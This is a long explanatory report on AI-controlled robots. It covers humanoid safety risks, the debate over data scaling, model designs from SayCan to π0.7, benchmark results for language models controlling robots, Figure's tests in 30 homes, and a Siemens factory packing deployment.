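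Actions that nobody can undo are harder to deal with. A clinical officer can reject a bad suggestion from AI Consult, and a developer can delete bad code. But if a robot snaps a corroded bolt, the damage is done before anyone can review the decision. Learning by trial and error is also risky for robots, because some errors break things or hurt people.

Walking robots are especially dangerous. They stay upright by correcting their balance with powerful motors, so a robot that starts to fall may swing a metal leg very fast. Brooks advises people to stay at least three metres away from a full-sized one. Small humanoids are a poor guide to the risk because a robot twice as tall has about eight times the mass, and Brooks estimates that it needs at least eight times the energy to balance. Holson prefers robots with arms on a wheeled base, which don't fall over when they lose power.

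Factories can put a fence around a dangerous robot, but a robot doing the work of home health and personal care aides, the largest occupation in the United States, would be in constant physical contact with people. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks wrote in July 2026 that he had yet to see a robot repeatedly perform even one task of this kind, such as helping someone in or out of bed.

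### Will more data be enough?

Many researchers expect larger datasets and models to solve these problems. They often cite *The Bitter Lesson*, a 2019 essay in which the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued that general methods with more computing power eventually beat systems built on human expertise. That happened in chess, speech recognition and language. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, told journalists in March 2025 that capable humanoid robots were a "few-years-away problem", according to Scientific American.

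Brooks thinks this misreads the earlier successes. Speech recognition systems were trained on huge amounts of data, but engineers first split the sound into frequency bands, using techniques that telephone companies had developed to keep speech intelligible. Image recognition relied on network designs inspired by the visual system of animals. Nobody has a comparable way to record, store and replay touch. If videos of people's hands lack the essential information, more video won't supply it.

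He was mainly criticizing Tesla and Figure, which planned to train humanoids largely on video of people doing chores. Physical Intelligence's robots learned from teleoperation, which records the robot's own movements, so the company's results don't quite refute him. They do count against the idea that a robot needs humanlike touch to spread peanut butter or turn a key. The company also trained an ordinary model of images and text on the same demonstrations, without the earlier robot data, and it failed at every task. The robots succeeded because of their broad earlier training on movement, which supports the case for scale, though with robot data and not just video.

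Goldberg accepts that scaling up will probably work eventually and disagrees mainly about when. All of these people have money at stake. Huang sells the chips that larger models need, while Goldberg and Brooks have companies whose robots do narrower jobs.

### What the results of 2026 have changed

The shortage of data now looks easier to overcome. Xiaomi trained versions of its model on different amounts of data recorded with handheld grippers, then tested them on real robots in new rooms. The success rate on four tidying and packing tasks rose from 26% with none of this data to 53% with about 2,500 hours and 75% with 20,000 hours. Recordings made without a robot can therefore improve a robot's performance, and they can be collected in much larger quantities than teleoperation has supplied.

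Progress at this rate would still take a lot of data. The last doubling of the data added six percentage points. If every further doubling added as much, the model would need about 320,000 hours of data to reach 99% on those four tasks, but the gains had already begun to shrink. Holson estimates that each step towards handling more varied conditions takes about ten times as much data. He also warns that a robot that succeeds in a demonstration may fail with a different table, lighting or sock.

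The argument that robots need touch is also weaker, at least for tasks that a camera can see, but the mechanical limits of hands have changed less. In July 2026, Brooks kept his forecast that dexterous robot hands would not be generally available before 2030, and said that nobody had demonstrated a robot that could get around an ordinary cluttered home. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, he estimates that new research ideas take 10 to 20 years to lead to solid laboratory demonstrations, which suggests that a new kind of touch sensor would take a long time to develop.

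Reliability and safety problems are the causes of the lag that recent results have weakened least. Holson considers them the main remaining bottleneck, even though he has cut his minimum estimate for useful home robots from 15 years to six. The second set of challenges in his newsletter, *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics*, includes helping a person carry a coffee table through a door and taking the rubbish down a few steps to the kerb. A robot can win a medal with a single uncut video, but developing one that can be sold takes longer. Waymo's cars were driving on public roads in 2009, but Holson couldn't buy a ride in one until 2024.

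## How language models are connected to robots

To put a cup in a sink, a robot arm needs numbers that set the position of every joint, often dozens of times a second. Developers have several ways of turning an instruction in words into these numbers. They differ in how much of that work the language model does, and so in how much the robot benefits from what the model learned from text and images.

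### Choosing from a list of skills

*Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022) describes SayCan, a system in which a language model chooses from a list of 551 short skills that a kitchen robot has already learned, such as "pick up the sponge" or "go to the table". Other software controls all of the robot's movement.

The language model does not write the plan freely. SayCan computes how probable the model rates each skill's description as the next step in a reply to the instruction, and treats this probability as the skill's usefulness. A second network, which learned by trial and error, takes the camera image and estimates the chance that the robot could complete the skill from where it is. SayCan multiplies the two numbers, and the robot performs the skill with the highest product:

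score = P(the skill is the right next step, given the instruction) × P(the robot completes the skill, given the camera image)

The multiplication assumes that a failed skill makes no progress, and that a completed one helps only if it was the right choice. Suppose someone says "put the cup in the sink" while the robot faces an empty stretch of counter. With invented numbers, the first choice might look like this:

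| Skill | Usefulness | Chance of success | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the cup | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.045 |
| Find a cup | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.270 |
| Go to the sink | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.190 |
| Pick up the sponge | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.001 |

If SayCan scored skills on usefulness alone, the robot would try to pick up a cup that isn't in front of it. Because SayCan multiplies usefulness by the chance of success, the robot looks for a cup first. SayCan then adds "find a cup" to the text as a completed step and scores every skill again. With the cup in view, the chance of picking it up might rise to 80%, giving that skill the highest score. SayCan repeats this process until "done" scores highest.

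In a mock-up of an office kitchen, SayCan chose a workable series of skills for 84% of 101 instructions, and the robot completed 74%. Without the estimates of whether each skill would succeed, only 67% of the plans were workable. When Ahn and colleagues used a smaller language model with the same robot, workable plans fell to 70% and completed instructions to 61%. General knowledge from text clearly informed the robot's choices. For example, when a user had just worked out and wanted a drink and a snack, the robot brought water and an apple.

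A better language model won't enable a robot to make a movement it has never learned, such as lowering things into a sink. After the researchers added drawer skills to SayCan, it planned all 21 test requests correctly, but the robot completed only a third of them because the drawer movements often failed.

### Movements as words

A vision-language-action model outputs the robot's movements directly. Developers start with a model that can answer questions about pictures and train it further on recordings of robots performing tasks. *RT-2* (Brohan, Brown and colleagues, 2023) introduced the name and a simple way of doing this, in which each movement is written as a short string of text.

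When the model RT-2 is given a camera image and asked what the robot should do to put the cup in the sink, it outputs eight numbers, such as "1 128 124 136 121 158 111 255". The first shows whether the task is over. The next three set how far the robot's hand moves in each direction, the three after that set how it rotates, and the last sets how far the gripper opens. Each of these seven settings has 256 equal steps between its lowest and highest allowed values. If the hand could move up to 10 centimetres either way, one step would be about 0.8 millimetres. Each number is a token, the unit of text that a language model predicts, so the model can produce movements in the same way it produces words. The robot carries out the movement, the camera takes a new picture, and the model outputs the next eight numbers.

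Concepts learned from web data carried over well to robot tasks. RT-2 could put a strawberry in the bowl that held similar fruit, or pick out a rock to use as a hammer, though the robot recordings contained neither task. It should therefore be able to handle an unfamiliar cup in an unfamiliar kitchen. Brohan and colleagues got better results when they trained the model on web data alongside the robot data, probably because it otherwise lost some of what it had learned.

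RT-2 could only use the kinds of motion in its training recordings, which came from 13 robots over 17 months in an office kitchen. If no robot in those recordings ever turned a cup upside down to drain, RT-2 could not learn the movement from pictures of dish racks.

RT-2 was also slow. Its largest version produced one to three movements a second, enough to push a can across a table but not to fold a shirt. Writing out faster movements number by number takes a lot of text. *From π0 to π0.7*, a tutorial on Physical Intelligence's models, gives the example of an arm that needs seven numbers 20 times a second, or 140 tokens for each second of movement. A later method called FAST cuts this to between 30 and 60 tokens. It describes a stretch of movement as a sum of slow and fast waves, much as JPEG files compress photographs. This works because joints usually move smoothly.

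### Movements out of noise

Black, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *π0*, did not use tokens for movement. They attached a small network, the action expert, to a model that processes images and text and has about ten times as many parameters (adjustable numbers). The action expert outputs a chunk of 50 commands at once, enough for one second of movement by a robot that takes 50 commands a second. That robot carries out the first 25 and then switches to a new chunk.

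With chunks, a large model has to run only twice a second instead of 50 times, and the movement is smoother. But the robot cannot respond to anything new during a chunk. If someone takes the cup away just after a chunk begins, the hand keeps reaching for it for up to half a second.

The action expert produces each chunk by flow matching, a technique also used in image generators. It starts with random numbers and shifts them in small steps until they form a sensible movement. To train it, developers take a demonstrated chunk *A* and a chunk of random noise *ε*, and mix them in a random proportion *τ* between 0 and 1:

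*X* = *τA* + (1 − *τ*)*ε*

The network receives the mixture *X* and the observation *o*, which consists of the camera images, the instruction and the robot's joint angles. It outputs a direction *v*. The training loss is the average squared distance between this output and the direction that leads from the noise to the demonstration:

*L* = average of ‖*v*(*X*, *o*, *τ*) − (*A* − *ε*)‖²

(Black and colleagues print the target as *ε* − *A*, but their rule for generating movements works only with the opposite sign.)

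One number in the chunk might be how many centimetres the hand should move towards the cup. If the demonstrated value is 10, the noise is −2 and *τ* is 0.5, then the mixture is 4 and the correct output is 12. Half of the path remains, so adding half of the output, 6, to the mixture gives 10. When the robot is running, there is no demonstration to mix in, so the network starts from pure noise and takes ten steps, each adding a tenth of its current output.

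Starting from noise helps when there is more than one good way to move. Suppose half the demonstrators moved the cup round the left side of the tap and half round the right. A network trained to minimise its average error might output the middle route and hit the tap. With flow matching, some starting noise leads to the left route and some to the right.

The larger model still supplies the knowledge of what a cup and a sink look like, but training on movement can damage that knowledge. *From π0 to π0.7* describes robots that went for the wrong object after such training. To prevent this, Physical Intelligence stopped the action expert's training errors from changing the larger model, which learns about movement from FAST tokens instead.

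The tutorial also reports a test in which a later model, π0.5, depended more on robot recordings from a variety of environments than on web data. In unfamiliar settings, it succeeded 94% of the time with all its training data, 74% without the web data, and 31% without those recordings.

### Slow planning and fast control

A simple instruction can involve several decisions, for example when a cup is half full or a pan is already in the sink. Making these decisions takes a large model and some time, but the robot's arm needs new commands constantly. Many developers therefore use a slow model to choose the next step and a fast one to control the movement. In Physical Intelligence's Hi Robot, one model turns the request into short instructions such as "pick up the cup", and a second, similar to π0, carries them out. π0.5 uses a single model for both, but it still generates the short instruction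 before the movement.

*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) added a third part, an image generator that shows the controller what the scene should look like a few seconds later. The table compares how often the models produce something new.

| Model | Output | How often |
|---|---|---|
| RT-2, 55 billion parameters | One movement | 1–3 times a second |
| RT-2, 5 billion parameters | One movement | About 5 times a second |
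| π0 on most of its robots | Chunk of 50 commands | Every 0.5 seconds |
| π0.7, image generator | Pictures of the next goal | At least every 4 seconds |
| π0.7, controller | Chunk of 50 commands | Every 0.3 or 0.5 seconds on most robots |

On most of the π0 and π0.7 robots, the motors receive 50 commands a second, or one every 20 milliseconds. The model usually needs longer than that to calculate the next chunk of commands. π0 takes 73 milliseconds on a desktop graphics card. *Learning Native Continuation for Action Chunking Flow Policies* (2026) describes a model that takes about 170 milliseconds, during which its robot executes about six commands. The camera image used to calculate a chunk is therefore out of date by the time the chunk arrives.

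Suppose the current chunk moves the cup to the left of the tap, and the next one, based on that older picture, moves it to the right. If the robot switches halfway, the arm jerks and the cup may spill. The robot could pause for each new chunk, but this wastes time and produces stop-start motion that the demonstrations didn't contain.

Black, Galliker and Levine (2025), in *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies*, found a way to calculate the next chunk of commands while the robot carries out the current one. Their method starts the new chunk with the commands that the robot will complete during the calculation. The model then fills in the rest to match, as photo software fills in a missing part of a picture. The robot moved 20% faster than when it paused between chunks, and it could light a match despite delays of more than 300 milliseconds.

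The slow model can use almost everything it has learned from text, including to interpret phrases such as "not that one", but the controller receives only the slow model's output. If the slow model identifies a cup as fragile but outputs only "pick up the cup", the controller may grip it like any other cup.

### Learning from practice

The movement training described so far relies mainly on copying demonstrations, which has two weaknesses. A robot that copies can hardly become faster or more skilful than the person who controlled it. Small mistakes also take it into situations that the demonstrations rarely show. If the gripper closes slightly too high on the cup, the cup tilts, and because the training data includes few tilted cups, the robot's next movement is also more likely to be wrong. According to Physical Intelligence's *π\*0.6* (2025), copying can easily produce a robot that succeeds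 half of the time, but producing one that succeeds every time is much harder.

*π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) added practice through a method called Recap. The robot attempts the task many times, people record whether each attempt succeeded, and an operator sometimes takes over to correct a mistake. The researchers then train a value function, a network that estimates from the camera images how much longer the task will take. They retrain the policy on all the attempts, good and bad, with each movement labeled by whether it went better than expected. They can repeat the cycle to improve the policy further.

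The labels depend on a quantity called the advantage. Let *V* be minus the estimated number of steps left until success. For a movement that takes *N* steps,

advantage = *V*(after) − *V*(before) − *N*

Suppose the estimate is 200 remaining steps when the robot reaches for the cup, and the grasp takes 25. If the estimate then falls to 150, the advantage is −150 + 200 − 25 = 25, so the grasp saved 25 steps. If the robot has caught the cup by its rim and the estimate rises to 220, the advantage is −45. Recap can therefore label the grasp as bad even if the cup doesn't fall until the robot reaches the sink. The researchers rescale the values, but the principle is the same. When the robot is working, the developers set the label to "good", and the policy outputs the kind of movement that was labeled good in training.

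On some of the hardest tasks, Recap more than doubled throughput and roughly halved the failure rate. This improvement came from the robot's own experience and from human corrections, so text and images could not have produced it. But Amin and colleagues had to run the practice separately for each task, so each resulting model specialized in one task.

π0.7 combined such skills in one model. Ai and colleagues trained it on the specialists' attempts, along with ordinary demonstrations, failures and videos of people. If a model simply copied such a mixture, its movements would be mediocre. Each recording therefore came with a description of how long the task took, how well it went on a scale of 1 to 5, and whether the robot made a mistake. At run time, the developers ask for a fast attempt with quality 5 and no mistakes. π0.7 performed about as well as the specialists in making coffee, folding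 laundry and building boxes, and clearly worse when the researchers left these descriptions out.

π0.7 was also better than earlier models at following instructions that contradicted its training examples, such as putting the dishes in the bin and the rubbish in the tub for dishes. A person could talk it through an unfamiliar job, such as loading a sweet potato into an air fryer, and the researchers could then train its planning part on those spoken steps so that the robot could do the job without coaching.

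### Predicting the next picture

The image generator in π0.7 is a step towards a different design. For "put the cup in the sink", it produces pictures of the cup already in the sink, from several camera angles. The controller must then find the movement that leads from the current pictures to the predicted ones. Roboticists call this problem inverse dynamics, and it is easier than choosing a movement from the instruction alone. Ai and colleagues found that the model trained significantly faster with goal pictures, so they included these pictures in only a quarter of the examples.

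World action models, as described in *When Coding Agents Get Arms* (2026), generate actions together with predictions of what the robot will observe next. One of them, DreamZero, predicts video and movement jointly, and its developers report that it could perform tasks not in its training data. Runway used its experience training video models to develop *Praxis-1*, a model for controlling real robots that anyone can download.

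Prediction can also be used only during training. *From Foundation to Application* (2026) presents LingBot-VLA 2.0, which learned to predict what would happen next as well as which movement to make. It was trained on about 50,000 hours of robot recordings and 10,000 hours of video filmed from people's point of view.

Video shows how things move, such as how a tap swings aside or how water splashes out of a cup, which captions and still images mostly do not. This knowledge can carry over to a robot, but video contains no measurements of force. A predicted picture may also look plausible but show a position that the robot's arm cannot reach.

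### Direct control by general-purpose models

A general-purpose language model can also control a robot without the robot's owner training it further. In the older version of this approach, the model writes a short program. To pick up a cup, the program might call one function to locate it, another to plan a path and a third to close the gripper. *SimEX* (2026) points out that the results often depend on how carefully engineers designed those functions. Weaker models seem to depend on them more. *Generalizing Manipulation Skills with a Local Coding Agent* (2026) cites a comparison of coding agents in which ready-made, higher-level functions helped small models most.

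Newer models can control robots without such functions. *AgentRoboCritic* (Du, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) studied OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as it controlled robots on 12 sets of test tasks. The model receives the instruction, the camera images and a record of what has happened so far. It outputs numbers as text, such as a target position for the hand and how far to open the gripper. The robot moves, the model receives new images, and the cycle repeats.

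This approach improved quickly in autumn 2026. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) ranks robot policies by their odds of outscoring π0 on the same test. For two years, the leader's odds doubled about every five months, but from September they doubled about every five weeks. By 23 November, GPT-6.2 Astra's odds were about 100 to 1, and general-purpose language models held the top two places.

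Language models were still slow and expensive to use with robots. On a set of difficult tasks with real robots, the best model finished only one in ten. Each completed task took about 30 minutes and $115 in model use, most of it spent on failed attempts. A single attempt would take about three minutes and cost about $12, so a more reliable model could be much cheaper per completed task even at the same price and speed.

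Du and colleagues investigated what went wrong by having GPT-6 Astra state an aim, such as "close the gripper on the cup", before each action and then judging whether the action achieved it. Only 0.2% of failed actions involved a different object, category or order from the one stated. That figure probably makes the model look better than it was, because if it had aimed for the wrong cup and picked it up, the action would have counted as a success.

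Far more often, the model failed to grasp the object. Three out of five failed grasps went wrong as the gripper closed, usually because it was slightly too far to one side or at the wrong depth. Knowledge of what to pick up carried over from text and images much better than knowledge of exactly where it was.

GPT-6 Astra also judged the outcomes in this study. People who independently labelled 400 of the actions agreed with it on 79% of the outcomes, and on more than 90% after reviewing the disagreements.

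It is unclear how much of the autumn's progress came from text and images. Among 21 language models, those better at coding were usually better at controlling robots, but GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 controlled robots much better than their coding scores would predict. Playground suggests that their developers trained them specifically for robots, though public results cannot confirm this.

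### What robots still need

A robot has to remember what it can no longer see, such as a cup behind a cupboard door. π0.7 receives up to six earlier images from each camera, taken a second apart, so they cover only the last few seconds. Other models in the series also keep written notes on their progress. A general-purpose model can keep a longer record of its actions and images, but it then has more to process each time it chooses a movement.

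Most of these designs also lack touch sensing. π0 receives images and joint angles but no pressure readings, so it can detect a wet cup slipping only once the cup has visibly moved. This matters even more when parts have to fit together exactly. When GPT-6 Astra had to assemble or insert parts using only cameras, its most common failure was misaligning them. Across all 12 sets of tasks, it recovered from only about one in three alignment failures, and extra attempts did not help much.

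These models are hard to run quickly on a robot's own computer. RT-2's largest version ran on Google's servers because no computer on the robot could handle it. Even π0 ran on a separate computer when it controlled a mobile robot, and the network added 13 milliseconds to each calculation. A weak connection would cause a longer delay, and if the connection failed, the robot would soon run out of commands. Developers can put a smaller model on the robot, but smaller versions of RT-2 were worse with unfamiliar objects and rooms.

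Robots also need to notice and correct their own errors. GPT-6 Astra was fairly good at this. Half of its successful attempts included at least one failed action, and it eventually corrected 58% of all failures. But in almost 10% of its grasp failures, the model continued as if the gripper still held the object when it was already empty.

Finally, a policy has to work on new hardware. Robots differ in the length of their arms, the position of their cameras and the commands their motors accept, so developers usually collect new demonstrations for each type of robot. *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model* (2026) reports that the first LingBot-VLA, with 80 demonstrations per task on one type of robot, outperformed π0.5 with 130. π0.7 folded T-shirts with a pair of longer, heavier arms, although its training data included no laundry demonstrations on those arms. It did as well as expert operators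 on their first attempts with the same arms. However, all the arms in that study had grippers with two parallel fingers, so the result is only weak evidence that a policy could work on a robot with a jointed hand.

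## Laboratory and home tests of AI-controlled robots

Developers have two main ways to test a robot, on real robots or in simulations, as *How do We Quantify Progress in Robotics?* explains. They can't use a fixed set of recordings the way they use a fixed list of questions for a chatbot, because every movement changes what the robot sees next. If the gripper knocks over a cup, the next image has to show a fallen cup.

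NVIDIA's *How to Evaluate General-Purpose Robot Policies for Real-World Deployment* describes tests on real robots as slow, expensive and hard to reproduce, and favours simulation for large-scale testing. A simulation can run far more trials, but its friction and contact may differ from those of real objects. NVIDIA reports that policies rank in much the same order in its RoboLab simulation as on real robots in RoboArena, a shared testing scheme that Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues (2025) introduced. The simulated success rates could still be wrong, since the ranking would be the same if every policy succeeded twice as often in simulation as with real objects.

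### Choices that change a score

Testers differ in how much practice and help they give a model. In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), each language model practised every task five times with a simulated humanoid and kept the notes and code it wrote. It was then tested in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts. Le Fil Robotique's *GPT-6-Astra a-t-il atteint l'intelligence incarnée ?* (2026) describes a study that gave more help, letting the model learn from demonstrations and take many more steps than usual.

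The wording of an instruction can matter too. 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* describes a simulated contest, RoboColiseum, in which a language model recognised a pot but gripped it badly. When the testers told it to hold the handles, it lifted the pot without trouble. In another experiment, the testers stopped telling the model how far its movements had missed their targets. Its success rate fell only from 90% to 80%, but the average time rose from 33 minutes to 58. A 40-minute limit would probably have made the difference in success much larger.

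In November 2025, the leading team in Stanford's BEHAVIOR challenge, a simulated test of household chores, completed 12.4% of the tasks on the hidden test but scored 0.26 out of 1 with partial credit. BEHAVIOR's *Challenge Leaderboard* lists two other teams that completed almost the same share of tasks, 11.4% and 10.8%, but had partial-credit scores of 0.25 and 0.16. Partial credit helps researchers distinguish robots that nearly finish a task from those that barely start, but the difference may not matter to someone who needs the chore finished.

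A company's video counts as a test only if the company also reports the failures. Figure, a Californian maker of humanoid robots, showed one unloading and reloading a dishwasher in 61 consecutive actions over four minutes. Figure gave no error rate or number of attempts, as The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty* points out, so the video could show one success among many failures.

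### What a ninefold gain means

Playground's Robot Intelligence Index combines results from many benchmarks into one rating per policy, much as chess players have ratings. A lead of *D* points gives a policy the following odds of outscoring a rival on the same benchmark:

odds = 10^(*D*/400)

On 23 November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra had 2,051 points in the index. π0, the best policy in it two years earlier, had about 1,250. The gap of roughly 800 points corresponds to odds of 100 to 1 in favor of GPT-6.2 Astra.

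Playground reports that relative capability rose more than ninefold in three months, compared with 2.4-fold in the year to August. These multiples refer to the odds of outscoring π0, not to the number of tasks a robot completes. A ninefold rise to 100 to 1 implies starting odds of about 11 to 1, so the leader's chance of outscoring π0 went from 92% to 99%. In rating points, the gains were about 380 in three months and 150 in the previous year. The acceleration is still striking, but a policy can beat a weak rival almost every time and fail at most of its tasks. If π0 finished one task in 100 and another policy finished ten, the other policy would win nearly every comparison.

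The same index also tracks the share of tasks that the best policy completes at least 80% of the time. On five benchmarks, this share rose from 17% to 25% in a year and then to 43% over the next three months. Precision tasks showed no measurable progress in the year to August, but the best policy's odds of completing them then rose 21-fold.

Robots still fail most of the difficult tasks outside simulation. The best language model finishes only one in ten of the hardest tasks in RoboDojo-RC, a benchmark with real robots. Playground projects that the best model would finish about nine in ten within a year if the pace since September continued, or about a quarter at the slower pace of the past two years. The faster projection depends heavily on Claude Fable 5.2 and then GPT-6.2 Astra, which raised the top rating by 281 points within little more than a week, about three-quarters of the three-month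 gain. Policies built specifically for robots stayed on the slower trend.

Playground also offers to evaluate developers' models, so it benefits from interest in its rankings. Outsiders have few other rankings to check Playground's against, since *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* found many robot benchmarks but few that anyone keeps up to date.

### GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 in other tests

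A separate test on real hardware supports the claim of rapid progress. XDOF, a robotics infrastructure company, had GPT-6.2 Astra control two-armed robots in its Ember-0 benchmark, which has 16 tasks with 30 attempts at each. The model succeeded 41.2% of the time, according to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), compared with 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier. GPT-6.2 Astra was also the first model to tie a knot in a rope and to spread out a T-shirt. Earlier models had failed at these tasks in all 143 valid attempts.

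In the simulated humanoid test by Artificial Analysis, GPT-6.2 Astra completed 61 of 100 attempts and Claude Fable 5.2 completed 43. With partial credit, they scored 71.0 and 57.5. Every model walked the robot to its goal without disturbing a package every time. GPT-6.2 Astra also succeeded every time at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding numbers on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart that arrived by conveyor. But it attempted each of these three tasks only ten times, and a robot with a true success rate of 74% would have a one-in-twenty chance of ten successes in a row.

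Household chores went much worse. In 90 attempts across all the models, the robots put only five dishes in the dishwasher rack and no laundry in the washing machine. A single average for "household and industrial tasks" therefore combines solved problems with ones on which there has been almost no progress.

RoboColiseum tested an earlier group of models and found a similar split. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 76.3% and GPT-6 Astra 76.0%. The language models beat specialised robot policies at following instructions and understanding space, but all four lost to a specialised policy called Paimon on general manipulation, which included opening doors and pouring. Ember-0 suggests that newer language models have improved at handling objects, though XDOF's tasks differ too much from RoboColiseum's for a direct comparison.

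### Thirty unfamiliar homes

In September 2026, Figure tested its Helix 2.5 model in conditions closer to those a customer would face. The company rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and had humanoid robots tidy living rooms, fold towels and make beds. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that the robots completed 56% of trials, compared with 9% for a model trained without Figure's recordings of human behaviour.

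Park's *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (2026), a Korean account of the test, reports that Figure gave no partial credit and counted a trial as a failure if a person had to step in for safety. Staff scattered the toys, crumpled the towels and messed up the beds without following a fixed layout. The robot had one minute per toy, three minutes per towel, and one minute for each pillow and each side of the duvet.

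| Chore | What the robot had to finish | Without human-behaviour data | With human-behaviour data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidying toys | 13 to 15 toys in a basket | 7 of 140 (5%) | 56 of 140 (40%) |
| Folding towels | Four towels folded and in a basket | 12 of 140 (9%) | 87 of 140 (62%) |
| Making a bed | Two pillows and the duvet in place and flat | 16 of 140 (11%) | 94 of 140 (67%) |
| All three | | 35 of 420 (8%) | 237 of 420 (56%) |

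Figure's text gives 9% for the weaker model, but the counts in its chart work out at 8.3%.

Tidying toys probably had the lowest score because it gave the robot more chances to fail. If the robot had an equal, independent chance of success with each of the 14 toys, a 40% success rate for the whole job implies about 94% per toy, so the low score doesn't mean that toys were hard to pick up. The same calculation gives 89% per towel.

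Both models had the same design and training on the three chores, so the extra data very likely caused the improvement. That data comes from Index, a collection that was growing by about 50,000 hours of human experience a day, according to 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*. However, the weaker model started with random settings, whereas Figure's previous model had started from one already trained on images and text. The experiment therefore shows that training on recordings of people is much better than no earlier training, but not that it is better than training on web data.

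Others in the industry responded that the model doesn't generalise at all, according to 极客公园's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026). That goes too far if Figure followed its own rules, because the training for the chores didn't include the homes or the toys, towels and bedding used in the test. But Figure had trained the robots on all three chores elsewhere, with a separate version of the model for each, so the test doesn't show whether they could do a chore they hadn't been trained on, such as cleaning a bath.

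The average also doesn't show how results differed between homes. A 56% success rate could mean that the robot succeeds about half the time everywhere, or that it always succeeds in 17 homes and never in the other 13. In the second case, Figure could use trial visits to find the households where the robot works and sell it to them. Figure's chief executive, Adcock (2026), posted four hours of footage from the homes, but this is probably only a selection. 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026) describes a video in which folding four towels took over five minutes. At that speed, the 87 successful towel trials alone would last more than seven hours.

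### Tasks per hour and time between interventions

In most tests, a person puts everything back after each attempt, but a robot at work has to start each task with objects wherever the last task left them. Tommoro Robotics' *Habilis-β* (2026) reports that the performance of models with high success rates in single attempts can deteriorate quickly when they repeat a task, because objects drift out of position and small errors build up.

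The company therefore proposes running a robot continuously for an hour and reporting its throughput, in completed tasks per hour, and its mean time between interventions. The second measure is the length of the run divided by the number of times a person had to help, including resets after the robot exceeded its time limit.

A robot's success rate can be misleading on its own. For example, a hypothetical careful robot takes two minutes per attempt and succeeds 95% of the time, while a fast one takes 30 seconds and succeeds 85% of the time. After each failure, the robot waits while a person fixes the problem.

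| Robot | Time to fix a failure | Tasks per hour | Minutes between interventions | Minutes of human help per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 1 minute | 28 | 41 | 1.5 |
| Fast | 1 minute | 78 | 4 | 14 |
| Careful | 10 minutes | 23 | 50 | 12 |
| Fast | 10 minutes | 26 | 13 | 45 |

If failures are easy to fix, the fast robot does almost three times as much work as the careful one, despite its lower success rate. If each failure takes a person ten minutes to fix, the fast robot does only slightly more work than the careful one and occupies that person for most of the hour.

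The table also shows a weakness in the proposed measure. When failures take longer to fix, the fast robot's time between interventions rises from four minutes to 13, although its behaviour is the same. This happens because the robot spends more of the hour waiting, and it can't fail during that time. Buyers would learn more from the minutes of human help per completed task.

Tommoro Robotics tested its model Habilis-β against Physical Intelligence's π0.5 on a logistics task with a real humanoid. Habilis-β completed 124 tasks per hour, 6.5 times as many as π0.5's 19, and its success rate was about four times as high (82.7% against 19.6%). It needed help every 137 seconds, so a person would have to stay nearby. Tommoro also designed the test, so π0.5 might do better in an independent one.

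### From a test to a paid job

Tests with a few dozen attempts can reveal large differences between models, but they can't establish the reliability that many jobs need. A robot that succeeds in all 30 of its attempts could still have a failure rate of almost 10%, which would mean nearly 50 failures in a shift of 500 items. To be reasonably sure that it fails less than once in 1,000 attempts, testers would need about 3,000 attempts without a failure. XDOF, which can run 480 trials a day on six workstations, would need more than six days to test one task that thoroughly.

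A poor score may also understate what a robot could do at work. Figure deliberately varied the homes and objects in its tests. A laundry can use identical towels, a fixed table and constant lighting, and can train the robot for that one job. A robot that fails in many unfamiliar homes might therefore work reliably at a single workstation.

How much an incomplete job matters also varies. A robot that puts away 13 of 14 toys fails Figure's test, though many parents wouldn't mind picking up the last one. A robot that loads 13 of 14 glasses and smashes the other would score well on a test that gives partial credit, but a restaurant might have to stop work to clear up the broken glass. Speed matters less in a home where the robot works while everyone is out. A robot that takes just over five minutes to fold four towels would fold fewer than 48 an hour, which may be enough for a family but not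 for a hotel.

A laundry considering such a robot could test it on its own bench for several full shifts, with nobody tidying up between attempts. Staff would count the finished towels, the damaged towels and the minutes they spent helping the robot.

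## Records from robots at work

Companies that use AI-controlled robots rarely publish how many items the robots finish, how many they damage and how much help they need. Most available figures come from firms that sell the robots or the models inside them, and these sellers can choose which site, shift and measure to report. The most detailed account comes from Siemens, which tried a robot in its own factory and found the results disappointing.

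### Packing bags at a Siemens factory

*A Factory-Floor Deployment Case Study of VLA Pipelines for Industrial Packaging Task* (Zhu, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-armed robot at a Siemens factory in Erlangen, Germany. The robot's only job was to take a transparent bag, containing a manual and a connector cable, from a bin of similar bags and put it in a cardboard package next to the main product. Nothing could stick up above the product, because the package had to close flat.

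The team further trained Physical Intelligence's π0.5 on demonstrations of this job. They worked out the method at a mock workstation in a laboratory, where they recorded about 900 demonstrations. A person would normally shake the bag to drop the contents to the bottom, then curl it to fit the space. Operators couldn't demonstrate either movement consistently by remote control, and the model handled repeated shaking poorly because it has no memory. In the revised method, one arm lifts the bag so that gravity settles the contents, then puts it in the package. The other arm pushes in anything that sticks out and presses the bag flat.

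The team also adapted the workstation by printing special fingertips for the grippers, adding light panels, and fixing the box and the bin in place. Although the model had been trained on many kinds of objects and rooms, it still benefited from the kind of controlled surroundings that conventional factory robots need.

In about two weeks at the factory, the team recorded another 2,535 episodes averaging about 14 seconds each, or roughly ten hours of movement in total. They made the job harder in stages, moving on only after the robot reached at least 70% success in testing.

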